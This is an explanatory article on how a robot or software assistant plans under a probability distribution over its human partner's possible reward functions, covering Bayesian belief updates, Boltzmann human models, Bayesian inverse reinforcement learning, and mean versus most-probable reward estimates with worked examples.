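# Planning with a belief over reward functions in human-robot teams

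## A robot that is unsure what its human partner wants

Planning with a belief over reward functions is a way for a robot to choose actions when it works with a person whose aim it cannot observe. A *reward function* is a rule that scores each state of the world and each action by how well it serves the person's aims. The person knows the true reward function, but the robot starts with only a set of candidates and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities as it watches the person act, and it ranks its own possible actions by their expected reward under those probabilities.

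In this literature, "robot" can mean a software assistant as well as a physical machine. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes one assistant that opened doors for a player crossing a grid of rooms, and another that guessed which folder a computer user was heading for and offered shortcuts to it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without having seen the plan. A mechanical arm handing parts to a mechanic has the same problem of not knowing exactly what its partner wants.

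This subject combines two lines of work, each of which had a paper at the same artificial intelligence conference in 2007. In a conference paper with the same title as their later article, Fern and colleagues treated the goal of the person being assisted as the hidden part of a planning problem and looked for the help that would lower the expected cost of reaching it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) studied how to learn rewards from behaviour in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a record of an expert's actions to compute a probability distribution over the reward functions the expert might be pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) joined the two in what most authors now call an assistance game, in which human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows.

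Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee to explain what it means for a robot to share a human's reward function. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. Its objective is always to get the human as much reward as possible, and watching people changes only its information about that reward.

### States, actions and values

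Planning with a belief over reward functions builds on the theory of Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of acting step by step in an uncertain world. The definitions here follow *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998).

A *state* $s$ describes everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as where the robot and the person stand and which parts lie on the bench. An *action* $a$ is something an agent can do in a state. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. The next state depends only on the present state and action, which is called the Markov property.

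A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, a mapping from each state to an action or to a probability for each action. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the *discounted return*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts for 7.29. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the same sum is the expected total reward in a task that has probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step. For a task that is sure to end, $\gamma$ can simply be 1.

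The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right].$$

The *Q-value* is the same quantity with the first action left free. It is the expected return from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

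The best policy has value $V^*$ and Q-value $Q^*$. In each state it takes an action with the highest $Q^*$, so $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. A planner can compute both by value iteration, which starts with every value at zero and repeatedly applies the two relations above to every state until the values stop changing.

All of this assumes that the robot knows the reward function. A different reward function may change every Q-value, so a robot with ten candidate reward functions has ten Q-values for each action and needs a way to weigh them against each other.

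### A visible world and a hidden reward

Each candidate for what the human wants is a *reward hypothesis* $\theta$. The reward at each step, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, depends on the state $s$, the human's action $a_H$, the robot's action $a_R$, and which hypothesis is true.

$\theta$ can take very different forms. For Fern and colleagues, it is one goal from a finite list, such as the dish a cook has in mind. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earns a reward of $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. In the Minecraft work, it is the complete grid of blocks that makes up the finished house. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming assistant, it could be the set of tests the finished code has to pass.

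The order of events is that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

1. Chance draws an initial state and a $\theta$ from a distribution that both partners know. The human sees $\theta$; the robot does not.
2. At each step both partners see the current state $s$ and choose their actions at the same time.
3. Each then sees what the other did, and both earn the reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$.
4. The world moves to a new state with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$, and the next step begins.

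The robot can't observe the reward it earns in step 3, so its policy takes in past states and actions but not past rewards. If it could see its reward after every move, it could often work out $\theta$ from those rewards and would have much less need to watch the human.

Other papers order the moves differently. Fern and colleagues have the person and the assistant take turns. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the human move first at each step, so that the robot can respond to what it has just seen. With simultaneous moves, the robot can't use the human's action until its next choice. The mathematics of learning from an action is the same either way.

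The setting also rests on assumptions that may not hold for real people. $\theta$ stays fixed for the whole task, whereas *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preference to change from round to round. The human also knows $\theta$ from the start, but *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like. Finally, both partners can observe the full state of the world, although the robot cannot observe the reward.

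### Why this is a POMDP

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and instead gets observations whose probabilities depend on it. Kaelbling and colleagues motivate the idea with a robot lost in an office building where many corridors look alike, then illustrate it with four cells in a row. The robot recognises the third cell, the goal, when it arrives there, but the other three look identical. It can move east or west, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three other cells, moves east, and does not see the goal. The probabilities that it is in cells one, two and four are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

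That list of probabilities is the robot's *belief*. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, so a robot that has it would gain nothing from the full record of its earlier actions and observations. The single most probable state is a poorer summary, because a robot that is nearly certain of its location can have the same best guess as one that is nearly lost, and only the lost one has much reason to stop and look for a sign.

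The reward hypothesis $\theta$ now takes the place of the robot's location. The complete state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the robot observes $s$ at every step but never observes $\theta$. Fern and colleagues describe this as a set of MDPs, one for each possible goal, all with the same states. The assistant starts the task in one of them without knowing which. $\theta$ is simpler than the hidden state in most POMDPs because it never changes during the task, but it determines the reward function.

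One ingredient is still missing. The robot needs some account of how the human behaves, because the human's actions move the world and are also its only evidence about $\theta$. This is the *human model*, $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$, the probability that the human takes action $a_H$ in state $s$ if $\theta$ is the true hypothesis. With a fixed human model in hand, the robot can treat the human as one more part of its environment. The pair $(s,\theta)$ then moves according to

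$$P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a_R) = \mathbf{1}[\theta' = \theta] \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the hypothesis stays the same and 0 otherwise. The robot's expected reward for an action comes from the same kind of average over what the human might do:

$$r(s,\theta,a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)\, R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta).$$

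These two formulas, together with the observations $s'$ and $a_H$, make a single-agent POMDP. In a textbook POMDP, an observation depends on the state the agent has just reached, whereas the human's action depends on the state just left. Storing the last human action in the state removes this mismatch. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general result to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. The result holds when the human's policy is given in advance, but the problem becomes a game again if the human plans around the robot's belief.

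Since the robot always knows $s$, its belief only has to cover the hypotheses. The belief $b(\theta)$ is the probability of $\theta$ given everything the robot has seen so far. With two hypotheses, the belief is a single number between 0 and 1.

### How the belief changes

Suppose the robot holds belief $b$ in state $s$, the human does $a_H$ while the robot does $a_R$, and the world moves to $s'$. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to these events, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

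$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta')\, T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)} .$$

The transition probability $T$ is the same for every hypothesis. A dropped part falls at the same speed whether or not the human wanted it. So $T$ cancels from top and bottom, and what remains is

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta).$$

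Fern and colleagues run this update after each of the user's actions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the cancellation for any prior over reward functions and any human policy that reacts only to the current state. The robot therefore learns about the reward from the human's choices, and the state transitions that follow add no evidence.

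The transition probabilities cancel only if the robot can see the human's action. Fern and colleagues also treat the case where the assistant sees only that the world went from $s$ to $s'$. In their turn-taking version, the assistant does not act during this transition, so $T$ depends only on the state and the human's action. The assistant must sum $\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)\,T(s' \mid s,a_H)$ over all the actions the human might have taken, and the transition probabilities no longer cancel.

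The robot's own action also drops out of the update. The robot chose it without knowing $\theta$, so it gives no information about $\theta$. But the action does affect which state comes next, and some states reveal much more than others about what the human wants.

Here is the update in the smallest case that is still interesting, a task that will serve as the running example. A person at a workbench needs either part A or part B. The robot has no idea which, so its prior is 0.5 for each. The person takes a step to the left. People who want A step left from this spot with probability 0.6, and people who want B do so with probability 0.4. The two products are $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. Dividing each by their sum gives

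$$b(A) = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.20} = 0.6, \qquad b(B) = 0.4 .$$

Thinking in odds is often quicker. The step to the left is 1.5 times as likely under A as under B, so it multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, from 1:1 to 3:2. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise them to 9:4, which is a belief in A of about 0.69. An action is evidence only to the extent that the hypotheses give it different probabilities, regardless of how common the action is. If both kinds of people stepped left with probability 0.9, for example, the ratio would be 1 and the robot would learn nothing.

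The rule updates each hypothesis by multiplying its probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the person at the bench wants part C but the robot's list has only A and B, the robot will keep dividing its belief between those two. Fern and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their methods need the set of goals in advance, and they see no clear way to learn it from observation because goals, unlike states and actions, can't be seen directly. They answer that a designer can often write a list that is useful even if it is incomplete.

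### Where the human model comes from

The numbers 0.6 and 0.4 had to come from somewhere. One could count: watch many people who want A and record how often they step left. That takes a lot of watching, and with many states and many hypotheses most of the counts would be zero. The usual shortcut is to derive the probabilities from the rewards themselves, on the assumption that people tend to do what serves their aims and sometimes slip. The *Boltzmann model* makes this precise:

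$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a_H; \theta)\big)}{\sum_{a} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)} .$$

Here $Q(s,a_H;\theta)$ is the human's Q-value for an action if $\theta$ is the true reward. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the human picks them. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a human with $\beta$ near zero picks at random among all actions, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the human picks only among the best ones, each with equal probability. The formula has several names, including softmax and noisily rational, and the parameter is written with different letters.

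The running example fits this form. Suppose the person can only move left or right. A probability of 0.6 for left under A means that $\beta$ times the gap between the two Q-values equals $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The gap is then about 4 points of reward if $\beta = 0.1$, and about 0.4 if $\beta = 1$. A single choice cannot distinguish these cases, because a person with a lot at stake who chooses sloppily steps left exactly as often as a person with little at stake who chooses carefully. But for a given gap, $\beta$ determines how far a step moves the robot's belief. Suppose the gap is 4 points, with left better under A and right better under B by the same amount. A step to the left then moves the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.6 if $\beta = 0.1$, and from 0.5 to 0.88 if $\beta = 0.5$.

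A large $\beta$ does not guarantee that the robot finds out the truth, however. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out what happens when the observed action is among the best actions under both of two hypotheses. Say that $k$ actions are best under the true hypothesis $\theta^*$ and $m$ actions are best under the rival $\theta'$. A perfectly reliable human picks the observed action with probability $1/k$ in the first case and $1/m$ in the second, so the belief in the truth can rise only to

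$$\frac{m\, b(\theta^*)}{m\, b(\theta^*) + k\, b(\theta')} ,$$

which is below 1 as long as the rival had any probability to begin with. They illustrate it with a block-building task with two target shapes. At one point a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, while for the second a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. So $k=1$ and $m=2$. If the person wants the first shape and the robot starts out giving it a probability of 0.3, seeing a block go down at the side lifts that to $0.6/1.3$, or about 0.46. The robot still thinks the wrong shape more likely, and no higher value of $\beta$ will change its mind.

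Fern and colleagues compute the Q-values by removing the assistant's actions from the problem and solving for what the person would do alone. This avoids the need for a theory of how people respond to help. Assuming that people act as if they were alone is a reasonable first guess for simple but tedious chores, but it is less reasonable when they know that a robot is watching and act partly to show it something.

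Fern and colleagues also use the Boltzmann probabilities as a starting estimate, which they revise as they observe the user's real behaviour. They weight these probabilities as if they came from a certain number of imaginary observations. If that number is ten, a 0.6 probability of going left counts as six steps to the left and four to the right. If the user then goes left in nine of ten real choices, with the same goal and from the same spot, the estimate becomes 15 out of 20, or 0.75. In their experiments, the starting estimate was close enough to real users' behaviour for the assistant to be useful from the beginning.

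### Beliefs from demonstrations

A robot may have watched people do a task before it has to help with one. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function the agent is optimising. Early methods returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir argued that the behaviour seldom contains enough information to identify just one, and gave a four-state example. In one state, the expert's chosen action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. The expert could be trying to return to the first state because it is valuable, or to reach one of the other two. All three explanations are reasonable, so they proposed keeping a probability distribution over the possible reward functions.

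The calculation is the update from above, run over a whole recording. For a demonstration $D$ of $k$ state-action pairs,

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_H(a_i \mid s_i, \theta),$$

with the Boltzmann model for $\pi_H$. Multiplying the probabilities like this requires the expert to follow one unchanging policy, and Ramachandran and Amir assume as much. They also assume that the expert is trying to collect reward and is not experimenting. The prior $P(\theta)$ is a place for common sense. For a task with one or two goals, for instance, they suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones.

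Their formula combines the denominators of the Boltzmann model into a single constant, although those denominators depend on $\theta$. The product above keeps the denominators because without them, a hypothesis under which every action is worth more would gain probability whatever the expert did.

One can add up the probabilities of two hypotheses by hand to normalize them, but a separate unknown reward for every state gives a continuum of hypotheses and no formula for the total. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample reward functions. Their program starts from a random reward function and repeatedly tries a small change to it. If the change makes the reward function more probable given the demonstrations, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. The unknown total cancels out of this ratio.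 Finding the best policy for each new reward function takes the most computation, so the program keeps the current policy and repairs it only when a change in the rewards makes it suboptimal. After many steps, the reward functions it has visited approximate the posterior, and a robot can use them as its list of hypotheses.

They tested this on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two simulated experts that were good but not perfect. Their estimates came closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function, and the policies computed from their estimates lost less reward. No people took part, so the experiment does not show how well the Boltzmann model describes a human. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later gave $\beta$ its own prior and inferred it along with the reward, instead of choosing its value arbitrarily.

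### The payoffs in the parts task

In the running example, the robot has seen the person take one step to the left and assigns probability 0.6 to the person wanting part A. It can bring part A, part B, or a tray that holds both. Bringing the part the person wants gives a reward of 10, and bringing the other part gives −10. Bringing the tray gives 6 whichever part the person wants.

| Robot's action | Reward if the person wants A | Reward if the person wants B |
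|---|---|---|
| Bring part A | 10 | −10 |
| Bring part B | −10 | 10 |
| Bring the tray | 6 | 6 |

Any delivery ends the task, and there is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$.

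## Expected reward under a fixed belief

The robot at the workbench gives part A a probability of 0.6 and part B a probability of 0.4, and it has to deliver something now. Weighting the two columns of the payoff table by these probabilities gives one number for each delivery:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{part A:}\quad & 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2\\
\text{part B:}\quad & 0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times 10 = -2\\
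\text{tray:}\quad & 0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 6 = 6
\end{aligned}
$$

The robot should bring the tray. A robot that plans for its best guess brings part A instead. That guess is right six times in ten, but the robot earns 4 points less on average than it would by bringing the tray.

The tray is never the best delivery under any single hypothesis, because a person who wants A is better off with part A alone, and a person who wants B with part B alone. It is best only for a robot that doesn't know which hypothesis is true. If the probability of A is $p$, bringing part A scores $20p - 10$, which is more than the tray's 6 only when $p$ is above 0.8. A robot that acts on its best guess brings part A whether $p$ is 0.51 or 0.99.

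### One reward function in place of many

A delivery is a single action, but the same averaging works for plans of any length if the robot will learn nothing more about $\theta$ while it acts. Suppose the human has finished acting, so that the reward depends only on the state and the robot's action $a$. The *average reward function* is

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta).$$

The policy with the highest expected return under the belief $b$ is then the optimal policy for an ordinary MDP whose reward function is $\bar R$. The proof takes one line. For any policy $\pi$,

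$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_\theta b(\theta) R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The left side is the expected return under the belief, and the right side is the value of $\pi$ in the MDP with reward $\bar R$. Since they are equal for every policy, the same policy maximizes both.

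In the first equality, we move the average over $\theta$ inside the average over possible futures. We can do this because expectations are linear and because $\pi$ gives each future the same probability whichever $\theta$ is true. The transition function does not depend on $\theta$. The policy doesn't either, because the robot doesn't know $\theta$ and gets no further evidence about it.

Ramachandran and Amir proved the result in matrix form for rewards that depend only on the state. If $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under policy $\pi$, and $R$ is the list of rewards, one for each state, then the list of values is

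$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R .$$

Each row of the inverse matrix gives the robot's expected discounted number of visits to every state from one starting state. The value of that starting state is therefore the sum of the rewards weighted by these visits. The weights depend on the policy but not on the rewards, so for a fixed policy, the value under the average reward function is the average of the values under each reward function.

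Their theorem is stated in terms of loss, which is the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of the policy the robot follows. The best policy's value doesn't depend on what the robot does, so minimizing the expected loss from a given starting state is the same as maximizing the expected return. They also claim the result for any $p$-norm of the losses across all starting states, which is more than their proof shows. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely hypotheses. Going left loses 1 from either state under one hypothesis, and going right loses 1 from either state under the other. Every policy has the same expected return, so the average reward function cannot distinguish between them. But always going left has an expected loss of about 0.71 in the 2-norm, while going left from one state and right from the other has an expected loss of 1. This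 problem does not arise for a robot that starts from one known state.

With this theorem, the robot can solve one planning problem instead of one for every hypothesis. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, drew 100,000 reward functions from a posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. Each was a weighted sum of the same learned features of the game screen, so they could average the reward functions by averaging the weights. To score an existing policy under all 100,000, they measured its expected feature totals once, then multiplied them by each set of weights.

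The theorem also means that two beliefs with the same average reward function lead to the same plan, even if they differ in other ways. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a robot that infers a distribution over true rewards from a designer's approximate ones and then plans with the mean. The paper acknowledges that this method "disregards reward uncertainty while planning". Because the spread of the belief has no effect on the plan, a robot that should avoid bad outcomes even if this lowers the average reward needs a different rule.

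### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the theorem to their office-supplies example, where $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$. The human acts once, making two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then acts once, making 90 of either item or 50 of each. Only the robot acts in this second step, which they call the deployment phase, and it never sees its reward, so its belief stays fixed.

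At the start every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform on $[0, 1/3)$, with a mean of 1/6. If it sees one of each, the belief is uniform on $[1/3, 2/3]$, with a mean of 1/2. The expected rewards are:

| Robot makes | After two staples | After one of each |
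|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 75 | 45 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 15 | 45 |

After the human makes two staples, the robot should make 90 staples. It still doesn't know $\theta$ exactly, but this doesn't lower its reward, because 90 staples is the best choice for every $\theta$ below 1/3.

After one paperclip and one staple, the mixed option has the highest expected reward, 50, and here the remaining uncertainty does reduce the reward the robot can expect. A robot that knew $\theta$ would make 90 staples if it were below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it were above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Each of these ranges holds a third of the belief. The average rewards in them are 55, 55 and 50, so the informed robot would average 53.3. Further observation at this stage could therefore raise the robot's expected reward by at most 3.3.

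### Three kinds of point estimate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot's best deployment policy in two ways. Their text says that it maximizes the mean reward function, while their theorem says that it maximizes reward for the mean $\theta$. In the paperclip example these are the same, but in general they are not, and neither is the same as planning for the most probable $\theta$. "Point estimate" can refer to any of these:

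- **The most probable hypothesis.** The robot finds the $\hat\theta$ with the highest $b(\theta)$ and plans for $R(s,a;\hat\theta)$.
- **The mean hypothesis.** The robot computes $\bar\theta = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\theta$ and plans for $R(s,a;\bar\theta)$.
- **The average reward function.** The robot plans for $\bar R(s,a)$, which may not match any hypothesis on its list.

The theorem's guarantee applies to the expected reward $\bar R$. It also applies to the reward under the mean hypothesis $\bar\theta$ when the reward is linear in $\theta$, for example when $\theta$ is a list of weights on features $\phi(s,a)$. In that case, $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a) = \bar\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, so the two reward functions are identical.

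Now suppose a robot moves along a line, and $\theta$ is the position of the person's goal, which is 0 with probability 0.6 or 10 with probability 0.4. Stopping at the goal earns 10, and stopping anywhere else earns nothing. The mean of $\theta$ is 4, so a robot that puts the mean into $R$ stops at position 4, where it earns nothing whichever goal is right. The average reward function equals 6 at position 0, 4 at position 10, and 0 everywhere else, so a robot that maximizes it stops at position 0.

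How much reward the robot loses by planning with the mean parameter $\bar\theta$ depends on the shape of the reward function. If the robot loses one point for every unit of distance from the goal, it loses 4.8 points on average by stopping at position 4 and 4 points by stopping at position 0. If it loses the square of the distance, position 4 is the best choice, with an average loss of 24 against 40 at position 0. Even then, $R(s,a;\bar\theta)$ is the wrong reward function, since it gives a loss of zero at position 4.

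The parts task has no mean hypothesis, because A and B are only labels. We can create one by encoding A as the vector (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). The mean is then (0.6, 0.4), which is the belief itself, and the reward is linear in it. With this encoding, the theorem about the mean $\theta$ holds for any finite list of hypotheses.

When $\theta$ is continuous, the most probable hypothesis also depends on how $\theta$ is stored. After the human makes one paperclip and one staple, every $\theta$ between 1/3 and 2/3 is equally probable. If a programmer stores $\sqrt\theta$ instead of $\theta$, the density is highest at $\theta = 2/3$, and the robot makes 90 paperclips. If the programmer stores $\theta^2$, the density is highest at $\theta = 1/3$, and the robot makes 90 staples. Both choices have an expected reward of 45, when 50 was available. The average reward function is the same whichever of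 the three is stored.

### Mean or most probable?

Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean. As an estimate of the reward function itself, it has the smallest expected squared error, while the median has the smallest expected absolute error. They considered the most probable reward function less representative because the posterior in these problems typically has several peaks.

Choi and Kim argued the opposite in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), where MAP, or maximum a posteriori, means most probable given the data. They objected that the mean averages over every reward function with nonzero probability, including infinitely many under which the observed behaviour would be a mistake. The best policy for the mean can therefore contradict the demonstrations the robot learned from.

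Their example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the best policy always tries to move right. The learner sees the correct action in every state and has to estimate only the two end rewards. Planning with the most probable reward function recovers the best policy, but planning with the mean reward function makes the robot stay at the left end once it is there.

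This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Choi and Kim score the policies against one particular reward, while the theorem is about the average over all the rewards the learner still considers possible. Their prior also gives an advantage to the most probable estimate, because it peaks exactly at the true values, 0.1 and 1. Its mean is at about 0.47 and 0.54, because they restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. However, they report that with a uniform prior, which has no such peak, the mean does even worse and the most probable reward still gives the right policy. So the mean can override clear demonstrations, and a designer who trusts the demonstrator more than the prior has reason to dislike that.

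They also compared the two estimates on simulated grids, using ten sets of demonstrations. Both methods produced results in four settings. With the Gaussian prior from which the true rewards were drawn, the policy for the most probable reward lost less value in all four, in one case 0.16 against 2.21. With a uniform prior, it lost less in three settings and more in the fourth, 1.63 against 0.35. Under that prior, the weights of the most probable reward were also further from the true weights than the other estimate's in all four settings. Choi and Kim call their method consistently better on both measures, but their figures support this only for the Gaussian prior.

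The uniform-prior results also show that a worse estimate of the reward can produce a better policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats learning the reward and finding a policy that performs well as separate objectives, and a robot helping someone needs the policy.

The Gaussian results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. If the belief is right and the robot computes its mean exactly, no policy can do better on average over many tasks than the one that is optimal for the mean reward. There are several possible explanations. The simulated experts always acted optimally, whereas the learner used a Boltzmann model, under which experts sometimes make mistakes. The mean came from a sampler that needed much more computing time to converge than the search for the most probable reward. With only ten sets of demonstrations, the results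 could also be due to chance.

In a car-racing task, Choi and Kim found no important difference when the expert drove slowly. When the expert drove fast, the expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the policy for the most probable reward took 25, and the policy for the mean reward took 33. Both estimates put too much weight on speed: 0.29 for the most probable reward and 0.32 for the mean, when the true weight was 0.10. With the slightly higher weight, the car spent more time driving fast on the track before finishing.

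Two versions of one project later tested both estimates on Atari games. The learner saw 12 mediocre playthroughs ranked by score, but not the scores themselves. Brown and Niekum (2019) reported the first results in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, and Brown and colleagues reported the second about two months later. Each figure is the true game score averaged over 30 plays.

| Game | 2019, mean | 2019, most probable | 2020, mean | 2020, most probable |
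|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

Policies trained on the most probable reward scored higher in four of five games in the 2019 version and in two of five in the 2020 version. Several of these leads are small relative to the variation in scores. On Beam Rider in the 2020 version, for example, the gap is 365 points, while individual scores had a standard deviation of around 2,000. The 2020 version learned its features differently and drew twice as many samples, and the ranking on Enduro reversed by a wide margin. This suggests that the features and the training matter at least as much as the choice between the two estimates.

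Some newer work still uses the most probable estimate. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes this estimate for both the reward and the expert's own model of how the world works, and notes that standard methods could approximate the full posterior.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative recent results. It scored policies both under the true reward and on average under the belief, but did not test the policy for the most probable reward. The experiment used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each, and a scale on which a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100. With an accurate sampler, the policy for the mean reward scored 75 under the true reward and 112 on average under the belief. The best policy for the true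 reward scored 100 under the true reward and 64 on average under the belief. It walks freely through squares that the demonstrations never reached, and a robot that has seen only the demonstrations can't know that those squares are safe. Given what that robot knows, the policy for the mean reward does better on average, as the theorem predicts, although someone who knew the true reward would call it overcautious.

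The same experiment shows how much the policy's performance depends on the belief. Bajgar and colleagues also planned for the mean reward using an older approximation called AVRIL, which was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only about half the time. The resulting policy scored −22 under the true reward, worse than acting at random.

### Comparing points across hypotheses

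The parts table gives 10 points for the right part under A and 10 points for the right part under B. Adding them assumes that a point is worth the same under both hypotheses, and the theorem provides no way to check this.

In standard utility theory, as *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) explains, a person's preferences determine their utility function only up to its zero point and its scale. If $U$ describes someone's preferences, so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$. Now divide every reward under B by 100. A person who wants B still ranks the three deliveries in the same order and would still accept the same gambles between them. But the robot's averages are now

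$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{part A:}\quad & 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-0.1) = 5.96\\
\text{tray:}\quad & 0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 0.06 \approx 3.62
\end{aligned}
$$

and it brings part A. Boutilier (2003) identified this problem for any decision that averages over uncertain utility functions. Changing the zero point does no harm here. Adding 100 to every reward under B, for instance, raises all three averages by 40 and leaves their order alone. The trouble comes from the scale. A robot that plans for the most probable hypothesis avoids it, because it never compares points under A with points under B.

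The robot cannot infer the scale of the rewards from the human's behaviour unless it already knows $\beta$, because low stakes and careless choices can produce the same behaviour in the Boltzmann model. If $\beta$ has to be the same for everyone, the robot can infer the scale. With the smaller rewards, a person who wants B would step left with probability 0.499 instead of 0.4. But the robot would then conclude that a person who chooses carelessly has little at stake, which may not be true.

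The usual remedy is to normalize the reward weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this in two ways, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1, and calls them equivalent. They are equivalent for a single person's preferences, but they can lead to different decisions when a robot averages over several possible sets of preferences. Suppose a person is equally likely to care only about the first of two features or to care about both equally, and the robot must choose between 10 units of the first feature and 27 units of the second. If the weights add up to 1, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the first option wins by 7.5 to 6.75. If the squares add up to 1, the average weights are about 0.85 and 0.35, and the second option wins by 9.5 to 8.5. The Atari project used both conventions: Brown and Niekum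 fixed the sum of the absolute weights, while Brown and colleagues fixed the sum of the squares when they compared policies.

A normalization is therefore an assumption about how much people with different aims have at stake. This assumption is easier to defend when the hypotheses share a natural unit. If every hypothesis measures reward by the minutes the person saves, a minute is the same amount of time under A and B, though it may not matter equally under both.

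### When the human is still acting

The theorem assumed that the human had finished. While the human is still choosing actions, those choices depend on $\theta$, and the robot has to average over both together:

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)\, R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta).$$

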